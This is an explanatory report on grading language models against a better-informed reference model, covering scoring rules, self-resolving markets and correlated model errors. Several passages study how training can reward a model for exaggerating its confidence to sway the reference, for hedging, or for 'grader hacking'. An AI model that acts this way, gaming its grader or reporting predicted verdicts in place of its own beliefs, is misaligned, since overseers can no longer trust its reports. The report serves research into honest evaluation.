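# Grading AI outputs against a better-informed model instead of ground truth

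## Grading without ground truth: the setting and the terms

Developers test and train AI language models by grading what the models write. The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with the ground truth, which here means the correct answer or the actual outcome, not anyone's opinion of it. Often nobody has the ground truth when the answer must be graded. Developers then use a second model that knows more than the first, perhaps because it can search the web or has seen a worked solution, and treat its answer or verdict as the standard in place of the ground truth. This report calls the first model the graded model and the second the reference model, or simply the reference. A person or panel in the second role is also called the reference.

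Grading against a reference instead of the truth can change which answers score best. A student who knows that the marker has the right answer does best by working it out, but one who knows only that the marker has an opinion may do better by guessing that opinion or writing an essay that flatters it.

### Where the truth runs out

Some tasks can be checked automatically. In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with the known one, and in programming, it can run the code, so developers can train a model directly on the result. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), even these checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, puts "the vast majority of real-world tasks" beyond automatic verification.

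The simplest obstacle is time. The true answer to a question about the economy in 2050 will arrive too late to train a model this year. Causal questions are harder, because waiting does not help. If a government runs a health programme, nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred without it. Comparing places with and without the programme can also mislead. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, point out that forecasts of mortality may be higher with an intervention than without it even when the intervention works, since politicians may adopt it only where mortality is already high.

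Research-level work lacks an answer key by definition. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 unsolved questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They built answer checkers from language models but warned that such checkers "are often wrong". They use them mainly to reject bad answers before a human expert reviews the rest. Formal mathematics is an exception, because proof assistants such as Lean can mechanically check a proof written in their language.

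When an AI gives advice, the user can find out whether it was right, but only after grading it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot wrongly assures the customer that two of the televisions on offer have it. A customer who rates the conversation on the spot may rate it highly, and will discover the error only after getting the television home.

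Open-ended requests are also hard to grade because, as Huyen (2025) observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, they have so many good responses that no one could list them all to compare against. A grader of essays or summaries therefore needs judgment even when every relevant fact is already known.

### What it takes to be better informed

It seems natural that a grader should know more than the model it grades. Huyen considers the obvious objection that anyone with a better model could just use it to answer the questions. She replies that the better model may be too expensive or slow to write every response, so a company can have a cheap model write them all and pay for an expensive one to grade 1% of them. She also raises the harder problem that if graders must be stronger than the models they grade, no model can grade the strongest one.

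A better-informed reference is a way around this, because a reference can have more information without being more capable. For example, a model given the answer sheet has more information than the same model without it. Srinivasan and colleagues build on the idea that when the truth is unavailable, a respondent who has seen more than the others can take its place. The reference's information advantage is whatever it has that the graded model lacks. Four kinds are currently in use.

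Tools are the most familiar way for one model to be better informed than another. A model with a search engine or a code interpreter has an advantage over one that must answer from memory, just as someone who looks up a bus time on a phone has an advantage over someone who tries to remember it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the discovery of Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree.

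The next advantage is access to a solution or, more generally, to some hidden state. Examples are a teacher who marks homework with the answer key and an onlooker who can see every hand in a card game. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) describes methods in which one copy of a model sees the correct answer or an expert's demonstration and teaches another copy that has not seen it. This is usually called privileged information, meaning information that the teacher or grader has during training but the graded model never has in use.

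More computing time can also give a reference an advantage over the model it grades. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model makes many attempts at a task in parallel, a further step combines them into a single stand-in answer, and that answer is used to score each attempt. This advantage is the weakest of the four in one respect, because extra computation adds no new facts. A mistake common to all the attempts is therefore likely to survive in the combined answer.

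Finally, the owner of the television has hindsight after watching it for a month. In forecasting, hindsight comes from later news. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether the Trump administration would officially suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model could read articles published up to January 15, and a separate resolver settled the question using articles published afterwards. A reference with enough hindsight has the actual outcome, so it is no longer a substitute for ground truth.

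None of these advantages guarantees that the reference has all the information the graded model has. The person with the timetable may have missed a diversion notice that the passer-by read at the bus stop. Information is nested when the reference has everything the graded model has and more. Much of the theory depends on whether this condition holds.

### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose first that the truth eventually becomes known. There is then a well-understood way to reward honest probability forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back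 at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Write S(q, i) for the score of forecast q when outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if, for every belief p and every alternative report q, the average of S(p, i) over outcomes drawn from p is at least as high as the average of S(q, i) over the same outcomes.

The log score is the rule that matters most here. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

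S(q, i) = log q_i

The score is zero if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. It falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and wonders whether to report 0.95 to look decisive. With natural logarithms, the possible scores are these.

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at belief 0.8 |
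|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| 0.95 | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.640 |

The bold report scores slightly higher than a report of 0.8 four times out of five and much lower the fifth time, so its average score is 0.14 lower. Any other departure from 0.8 also lowers the expected score. The expected score of a report q is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), and its slope, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.8.

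Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. One example is a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely then expects to score 0.68 by reporting 0.8, 0.77 by reporting 0.95 and 0.80 by reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking has a related fault, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame for much of the confident error in language models. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that is 30% sure of its answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know".

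*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that two forecasting sites use proper rules: Metaculus uses the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is one if the event happened and zero if it did not. It is also strictly proper, and lower scores are better. A scheme gives an honest incentive if reporting one's actual belief has the best expected score, whatever form the answer takes.

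Reinforcement learning uses scores to train a model. In a common version, the model produces several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The score is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it.

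Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model in this way on 7,076 questions with known outcomes, sampling eight forecasts per question. When a question resolved yes, the update favoured the forecast with the highest probability of yes, so honest probabilities could score best only on average over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Training with the log score improved calibration on 965 new questions, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.110 to 0.043. The experiment also compared five strictly proper rules, and one of them, which concentrates its weight on forecasts near 0.5, left the gap at 0.095. Most of the rules had only one training run, so the exact ranking may not mean much. Still, an incentive for honesty determines which report is best on average, but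 not how close a finite amount of training will get to it.

### Three ways to use a reference

Now remove the outcome and put a reference in its place. There are three common ways to do it, and they create different incentives.

The grader can compare the graded model's answer with the reference's answer. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is retiring, describes the basic kinds of comparison: a check that returns one if two strings match and zero if they differ, and measures of how similar two texts are. If the reference's answer is fixed beforehand, the graded model can only predict it. When the reference is wrong, the graded model loses points for answering correctly, even if it has good evidence for its answer. The same problem arises with probabilities under cross-entropy scoring, in which the grader averages the log score over the reference's probabilities.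 A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 but predicts that the reference will give 0.6 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.6.

The reference can instead read the output and judge it. The reference may be a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, or a reward model, which is trained specifically to predict how good an output is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask a judge questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use the probability it gives to a favourable reply as the reward, without needing correct answers. This suits essays and advice, where no single text is right. But because the reference reads the output before judging it, the output can sway the verdict. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment by Wu and Aji in which two leading models of the time preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors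 to correct answers of about 50 words. In training, this can lead to what OpenAI calls "grader hacking", whose symptom is a model that scores well with the model grader and poorly with human experts.

These two methods are often combined. In one of OpenAI's examples, a judge sees the reference answer and gives a score of 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. A judge that has the reference answer should be harder to persuade that a wrong answer is right, but it may also mark down a good answer that differs from the reference.

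The remaining method grades each step of an answer instead of the whole. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train the graded model to match the reference's probabilities, which is called distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having a chess coach rate every move, and ordinary reinforcement learning to being told only whether you won or lost. Distillation rewards the graded model for resembling the reference. In one of the lab's examples, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. Grading with a larger model's probabilities penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

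### Belief or prediction

Paul Christiano and colleagues described the best-known version of this problem in 2021, in work on how to get an AI system to report what it knows. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. As long as the judge is right, the two give the same answers and so earn the same scores.

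Friedl and colleagues use a weather-reporting system to make the contrast precise. The system reads temperature, rainfall and wind from a station and answers questions about the weather. One day the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers check answers against a different station, the system scores best by ignoring its own gauge and inferring the wind from its other readings. If we change the example so that the developers grade against the jammed gauge, a system that has inferred that it is windy earns the point by answering that it is calm.

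They also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong, and a scoring scheme can still do a lot to make honesty the better strategy. When a scheme uses a reference in place of the truth, we therefore need to know whether a model scores best by reporting what it believes or what it expects the reference answer to be.

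## When a better-informed reference rewards honest probabilities

Under the cross-entropy score, a model does best by predicting the reference's output. Sometimes that prediction equals the model's own probability, so reporting it honestly earns the best score. Srinivasan and colleagues worked out when this happens for yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody will ever check.

### The best report is the expected forecast

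Call the reference's probability of "yes" r and the graded model's report q. For a yes-or-no question, the cross-entropy score is

S(r, q) = r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q)

A grader could get the same result on average by drawing a simulated outcome that is "yes" with probability r and applying the log score to it. Srinivasan and colleagues use the formula instead because the draw would only add randomness to the scores.

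The graded model has to report before it knows r, so it can only weigh up the forecasts that the reference might give. Write E[r] for the average of those forecasts, each weighted by its probability given everything the model knows. Since r appears in the formula only as a multiplier, averaging the score over the possible values of r just puts E[r] in its place:

expected score = E[r] log q + (1 − E[r]) log(1 − q)

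A forecaster who believed E[r] would expect exactly this from the ordinary log score. The log score is strictly proper, so the best report is q = E[r]. Only the average matters, so the best report is 0.5 whether the reference is certain to give 0.5 or equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.9.

This argument assumes that r does not depend on q. If the reference reads the report before forecasting, the choice of q also changes E[r], and the calculation gives a different result.

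### When the expected forecast is the model's own belief

Suppose the reference has all the graded model's evidence and some more of its own, and combines the two correctly. Its forecast is then the probability of "yes" given both sets of evidence. The model has not seen the further evidence, but it can average over what that evidence might be, and the average is the probability of "yes" given the model's evidence alone:

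E[ P(yes | model's evidence, further evidence) | model's evidence ] = P(yes | model's evidence)

So E[r] is the model's own belief. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, meaning that the best guess at a better-informed future estimate is the present one. A walker who expects the next forecast to give a higher chance of rain than her own estimate should raise her estimate now.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. The graded model gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the reference sees that signal plus an independent one that is right 70% of the time. If the model's signal points to "yes", the model's probability of "yes" is 0.8. The reference's own signal will also point to "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, in which case the reference will forecast 0.903. Otherwise, it will forecast 0.632. The reference's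 average forecast is therefore 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80. The model's best report is still 0.8, even though the reference's forecast is certain to be different.

The reference doesn't need much more information than the model for this to work. If it had only the model's evidence, it would also forecast 0.8. But it must be calibrated, and its information must include all of the model's.

### Hedging towards the prior

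If the reference doesn't have the model's signal, it forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 from its own signal alone. It is still perfectly calibrated, but its average forecast, given the model's signal, is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548, and that becomes the model's best report.

| Report | Expected score if the reference sees both signals | Expected score if the model's signal is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
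| 0.548 | −0.640 | −0.689 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | −0.850 |

When its signal is hidden from the reference, the model would score better by ignoring the signal and reporting 0.5 than by being honest. This failure is called hedging, and it means the model moves its report towards what somebody without its evidence would think. Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict another panel's forecast, creates the same incentive. A designer who knew how accurate both signals were could convert 0.548 back into 0.8, but designers seldom know this when the question can't be checked.

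### Swaying the reference

The obvious remedy is to show the reference the model's report. If the report is honest, the reference can infer the model's evidence from it, and the martingale property holds again. But the reference then gets part of its information from the model being graded, and the model can exploit this.

Suppose the model believes 0.6 but claims 0.9. Models like it sometimes do have evidence that would justify 0.9, so the reference takes the claim at face value. It then adds its own 70% signal and forecasts 0.955 if that signal points to "yes" and 0.794 if it points to "no". The model, which really believes 0.6, gives these a 54% and a 46% chance, so it expects an average forecast of 0.881. Its expected score is

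0.881 log 0.9 + 0.119 log 0.1 = −0.37

An honest report of 0.6 has an expected score of −0.67. The dishonest report scores higher because cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two forecasts that roughly agree near 0.9 score much better than two that agree exactly on 0.6, which score −0.67.

Now suppose the reference effectively knows the outcome, so no claim can change its answer. The model thinks "yes" has a 60% chance, so its expected score for the same lie, reporting 90%, is 0.6 log 0.9 + 0.4 log 0.1 = −0.98. Honestly reporting 60% still scores −0.67, which is now clearly better.

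A forecaster can even score better by reporting a probability on the wrong side of 0.5. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's signal leads them to believe either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second forecaster, who serves as the reference, has almost no information. A first forecaster who believes 0.49 scores about −0.693 by reporting 0.49 and about −0.055 by reporting 0.99.

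They also derive a formula that covers both hedging and swaying. With a little rearranging it becomes

E[r] = p + w(c − p)

Here p is the model's true belief, and c is what the reference would forecast from the model's report alone, before using its own signal. If the reference does not see the report, c is the prior. The weight w is the share of the uncertainty expected to remain after the reference uses its own evidence. The measure of uncertainty is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. So w is the average of r(1 − r), calculated as if c were correct, divided by c(1 − c). In the hedging example, c is 0.5 and w is 0.84, which gives 0.8 − 0.252 = 0.548. In the swaying example, c is 0.9 and w is 0.936, which gives 0.6 + 0.281 = 0.881.

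The reference rewards honest probabilities in two cases. Either c equals p, because the reference has the model's actual evidence, or w is close to zero, because the reference has so much evidence of its own that the model's evidence hardly matters.

### How further signals remove both failures

Srinivasan and colleagues take the second route. The table shows the expected score of a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 but reports 0.9, as the reference receives more independent signals, each right 70% of the time. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected score of −0.673 in every row.

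| Reference's own signals | Reference forecast the model expects | Expected score for claiming 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.325 |
| 1 | 0.881 | −0.367 |
| 2 | 0.857 | −0.419 |
| 5 | 0.790 | −0.566 |
| 8 | 0.739 | −0.678 |
| Outcome known | 0.600 | −0.984 |

The lie still scores better than honesty with seven signals, but narrowly fails to with eight. Hidden signals behave similarly. In the hedging example, a reference with eight signals raises the best report from 0.548 to about 0.70, still below the honest 0.8.

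The signals must be conditionally independent, which means independent once the true answer is fixed. If the answer is "yes", for example, learning that one signal wrongly points to "no" must not make it more likely that another does too. Srinivasan and colleagues treat such signals as a kind of informational substitute. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use that term for pieces of information that are each worth less to someone who already has the others. Complements are the opposite, because each is worth more to someone who has the others. If the answer is "yes" only when two fair coins match, seeing one coin is useless until you also see the other.

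For k conditionally independent signals that the model cannot see, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that

|E[r] − p| ≤ ¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

The symbol η is the smallest probability that any signal has of giving any particular reading, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Requiring it to be above zero rules out signals that settle the question outright. The symbol δ measures how informative the weakest signal is. For a given signal, 1 − δ is the sum, over all possible readings, of the square root of the product of the reading's probabilities under "yes" and under "no". This sum is 1 for a useless signal and 0 for a decisive one. It is 2√(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.917 for a signal that is right 70% of the time, and 0.8 for one that is right 80% of the time.

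The gap between belief and expected forecast therefore shrinks at least geometrically, though the rate depends heavily on signal quality. If η is 0.2, it takes 34 signals that are right 70% of the time, or 14 that are right 80% of the time, to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. These are worst-case figures, and the real gap is usually smaller.

A small gap does not guarantee that honest reporting scores best. In the paper's model, a forecaster can lie only by claiming to have received a different one of its possible signals. If those signals lead to clearly different beliefs, giving the reference enough evidence removes the gain from every available lie. Small exaggerations are harder to deter. Against the eight-signal reference in the table, a model that believes 0.6 gains nothing by claiming 0.9 but still gains 0.008 by claiming 0.7. A language model can write any probability, so if the reference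 treats every number as the model's true belief, some slight exaggeration will always improve the model's score. In that case, the theory can only give an upper limit on the gain, which falls towards zero as k grows.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues turn this into a self-resolving prediction market, which pays forecasters without learning the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal, sees the earlier forecasts and reports once. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability α, and the last forecast becomes the reference for grading the others.

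The market pays each forecaster for improving on the one before. If q is the new forecast, q′ the previous one and r the final one, the payment is

r log(q / q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too few new signals came in after theirs. To score T forecasters on average, the designer sets α, the probability of closing after each report, to 1/(T + k). For example, scoring an average of 50 forecasters with k = 34 requires α = 1/84, which gives each forecaster about a one-in-three chance of receiving the flat fee.

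The random closing also gives the last forecasters a financial reason to be honest. If they knew that they were among the last k, they would have none, and the final forecast, on which every payment depends, would be worth little. Because nobody knows when the market will close, even the last forecaster, whose forecast becomes the reference, expects that it might be scored.

Paying for improvement also discourages collusion. Without an outcome to check against, forecasters could all agree to say 0.5 and match each other perfectly. But in this market, a forecaster who repeats the previous number earns log 1, which is zero. Only the first forecaster can earn anything from such an agreement, by moving the market from its starting forecast. Everyone giving the same report is still an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change, but honest reporting is an equilibrium that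 pays better. When the payments are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so a market that starts at 0.5 costs its designer at most log 2, or 0.69 units, plus the flat fees.

Small changes to the design can stop it from rewarding honest probabilities. If each forecaster is instead scored against the forecaster a fixed even number of places later, forecasters can alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each then completely contradicts the previous forecast and completely agrees with the reference, which earns an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against a single final reference prevents this.

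The design also concentrates power in the last trader. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) praises the design but notes that this trader is "extremely powerful". If a tenth of the forecasters want to push the answer one way, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that one of them will trade last and set everyone's pay. The same work says it would be difficult to open such a market to everyone, and the proof does assume that every forecaster has an informative signal and no stake in the answer.

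There is little evidence yet on how the design works in practice. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment with a simpler design, in which people traded much as they do in ordinary prediction markets. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), expresses doubts about markets that pay out on their own final price. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The forecasts were good, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the forecasts' accuracy is not evidence that self-resolution works.

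### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The proofs assume that all forecasters share a prior, are rational and know each other to be rational, and have conditionally independent signals. All three assumptions are idealisations even for people, and independence looks the most doubtful for language models.

A common prior means that everyone would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Without it, nested information is not enough to reward honest probabilities. Suppose the reference in the first example sees both signals but starts from a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The model's signal raises the reference's probability to 0.5, and the reference's own signal then moves it to 0.7 or 0.3. The model's best report is 0.548, the same as if the reference had never seen the model's signal. *Carroll Mechanisms* also lists differing priors among the design's problems. Two copies of one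 model presumably come closer to a common prior than two models from different companies, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

Rationality is easier to test, because a rational reasoner's beliefs have the martingale property, which means that its current belief doesn't predict which way further reasoning will move it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six language models reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, models that started out confident tended to become more so. The slope of the change in belief against the initial belief averaged about 0.04 on forecasting questions and 0.10 on contested opinions. If a reference drifts away from 0.5 with a slope of 0.10, a graded model that believes 0.8 should expect the reference to give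 0.83, so it will score best by reporting 0.83 instead of 0.8.

That result matters most when the reference is the same model with more time to think, because the drift came from reasoning, not new evidence. The result was weaker in some settings. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a judge model inferred their beliefs from their text.

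The market also needs forecasters who can infer what others know from their reports. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders private clues that together settled a question and let them trade in a market based on a scoring rule. In theory, rational traders should always reach the right answer. The median market put almost all its probability on the correct answer in the two easier puzzles. It put 0.73 on it in a harder puzzle and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. Stronger models released by spring 2026 did better on the first three puzzles but not on the last, where their prices were near 0.5 instead of confidently wrong. These markets paid out on the true answer, so the failures came from the traders' reasoning, not from a lack of ground truth.

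The factor (1 − δ)^k depends on conditional independence, which there is good reason to doubt. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, much of it from the public internet. If a false claim is common there, many models will pick it up, so asking another model adds very little. Similar architectures and fine-tuning may have the same effect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting options rather than shared training. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI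 Oversight* (2025) also finds that models become more similar as they become more capable. If that trend continues, better references will be less independent of the models they grade.

Even highly correlated errors can be compatible with the assumption, though. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, subtracted the outcome from the forecasts of three older models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Both errors in each pair include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. Two calibrated forecasters with separate, conditionally independent 70% signals would have errors with a correlation of 0.84.

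Estimates of quantities give a cleaner test. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After removing that trend, which takes out most of the effect of the true answer, the researchers still found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' errors. They could not determine how much of this correlation came from similar training text and how much from the questions themselves. Asking one model repeatedly didn't help much either. Averaging thirty answers reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74% if the errors had been unbiased and independent.

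Studies of judges give an idea of what this does to k. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language-model judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the standard formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

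With n = 9 this gives 2.18, and adding more judges can never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) finds a similar result with a larger panel, whose 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Its panels improved when weaker but less similar judges replaced strong ones that duplicated each other.

Votes are not quite the same as signals in the market, but the comparison is discouraging. In the table of lies above, the false claim of 0.9 scores −0.42 against a reference with two signals, far better than the honest probability does. Adding more models of the same kind would barely change that. A reference that has run a search or read later news is better placed, because it adds facts from outside the shared training text.

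### From equilibrium to training

Even if the assumptions held, the main theorem would show only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if all the others are honest and expect honesty. It doesn't show how a group of forecasters would come to be honest, or whether a model would become honest when trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps towards a better score.

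When one model is graded against a fixed reference that never sees its reports, training moves the model's report towards the reference's average forecast over all the cases that look alike to the model. If the reference is calibrated and has all the model's evidence, that average is the true frequency of "yes" in those cases. This doesn't require an equilibrium, and the model doesn't have to be rational, share a prior or understand how it is graded. If the reference lacks some of the model's evidence, the same training teaches the model to hedge.

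When the reference does read the report, the result depends on the training method. One method treats the reference's forecast as a fixed target and moves the model towards it. In the earlier example, the model reports 0.9 and the reference's forecast averages 0.881, so the model's report falls slightly. The expected forecast always lies between the current report and the model's true belief, as long as the reference treats reports as honest and has some evidence of its own. Repeated steps therefore slowly bring the report back to 0.6. Reinforcement learning instead compares the scores of several sampled reports after the reference has read each one. A report of 0.9 scores −0.37 and one of 0.6 scores −0.67, so training makes the exaggeration more likely, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

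Models trained against each other could reach an honest equilibrium or one where they all give the same report. The market pays nothing for identical reports, which may persuade people to report honestly if they can compare the two equilibria. Gradient descent only compares nearby options. If every other model reports 0.5 whatever its evidence, a model that starts reporting its real belief loses points. Subtracting the previous forecast's score doesn't help, because it changes the score of every report being compared by the same amount.

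Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied this problem for peer prediction, which scores answers by how they relate to other respondents' answers. They considered "no-regret" learners, which in the long run do about as well as if they had used the best single strategy throughout. For every scheme in the broad class they examined, some pair of no-regret learners fails to settle on answering truthfully. The two can instead follow a fixed sequence of answers that ignores their signals.

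They also prove a more encouraging result about a well-known scheme in which two learners earn points for agreeing on the same question and lose points for agreeing across different ones. If both learners choose strategies according to the total reward each strategy would have earned so far, and favour the leading one strongly enough, they are certain to end up either both reporting their signals truthfully or both reporting the exact opposite. The proof covers signals with two possible values and sets no limit on how long this takes. Nobody has yet extended it to the self-resolving market or to large neural networks.

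## Forecasts graded against better or later forecasts

Forecasting is a good testing ground for these ideas because researchers can score forecasters against a reference and later check the forecasts against real outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) did this with a method that rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. They meant it for questions that never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent, but they also tried it on questions that would resolve within a month.

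### Aiming at a panel of superforecasters

In June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey site answered ten questions about the last day of that month, including what the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India would be. For each question, they gave a best guess and four other numbers marking out a range, from a value they thought the answer had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

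The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes, which the paper calls Brier scoring. Another group competed for the same prizes, but their forecasts would be compared with those of a panel of superforecasters, who had ranked in the top 2% across several forecasting tournaments. A control group entered a lottery for the prizes, in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

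| Group | People | Median error of best guess | Median error of all five numbers | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Lower errors are better. Zero is the control group's average and the unit is that group's standard deviation. The medians are all negative because a few very bad forecasters pull the average up.

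On best guesses, the panel-scored group did as well as the outcome-scored group (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. When all five numbers in each forecast were counted, the outcome-scored group did slightly better (p = 0.03), but this may not mean much. The measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the actual outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same best guess five times. It therefore favours narrow ranges, and the outcome-scored group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

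This was a fairly easy test for the method. The panel was much more accurate than the participants, and few members of the public know anything about oil prices or Indian case counts that a superforecaster couldn't find out, so participants had little reason to hedge. They also couldn't sway the panel, which did not see their answers, and the instructions told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a credible panel as to match the truth, but it didn't test what they do when they know something the panel doesn't.

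### Low effort, collusion and private information

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem of lazy agreement with three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number for how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who switched alone would lose the prize.

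The paper's solution is to include at least one forecaster who always does the work. If Bob and Charlie know the group includes such a person, they can only win by doing the work too, even if they don't know who that person is. This only works if they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number. On a question about the next century, careful forecasts may well differ widely, so the prize gives forecasters much less reason to do the work. To counter ordinary laziness, the paper suggests recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges reward the best written reasoning.

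Collusion is a simpler problem. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their numbers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team, monitoring the discussions, or using several teams and scoring each person against a random member of another team.

Private information is the hardest of these problems. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article that nobody else will see scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If each person's chance is only 1%, that figure rises to about 60%. Because the score depends on the other team's median, whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move that median.

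A forecaster may also expect the other team to be biased and adjust for it. The paper proposes using forecasters with such good records that betting on their biases doesn't improve the first forecaster's score.

The paper also has a mathematical model in which honest reporting is best, but the model assumes that forecasters start with no idea of the answer. Each forecaster gets a noisy estimate, which is also her best guess at everyone else's average. This no longer holds when forecasters share a starting point. Suppose the evidence moves each forecaster 80% of the way from the starting point to her own estimate. She should then expect the others' average to have moved only 64% of the way, so the prize gives her a reason to hedge.

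### A ranking of COVID-19 policies

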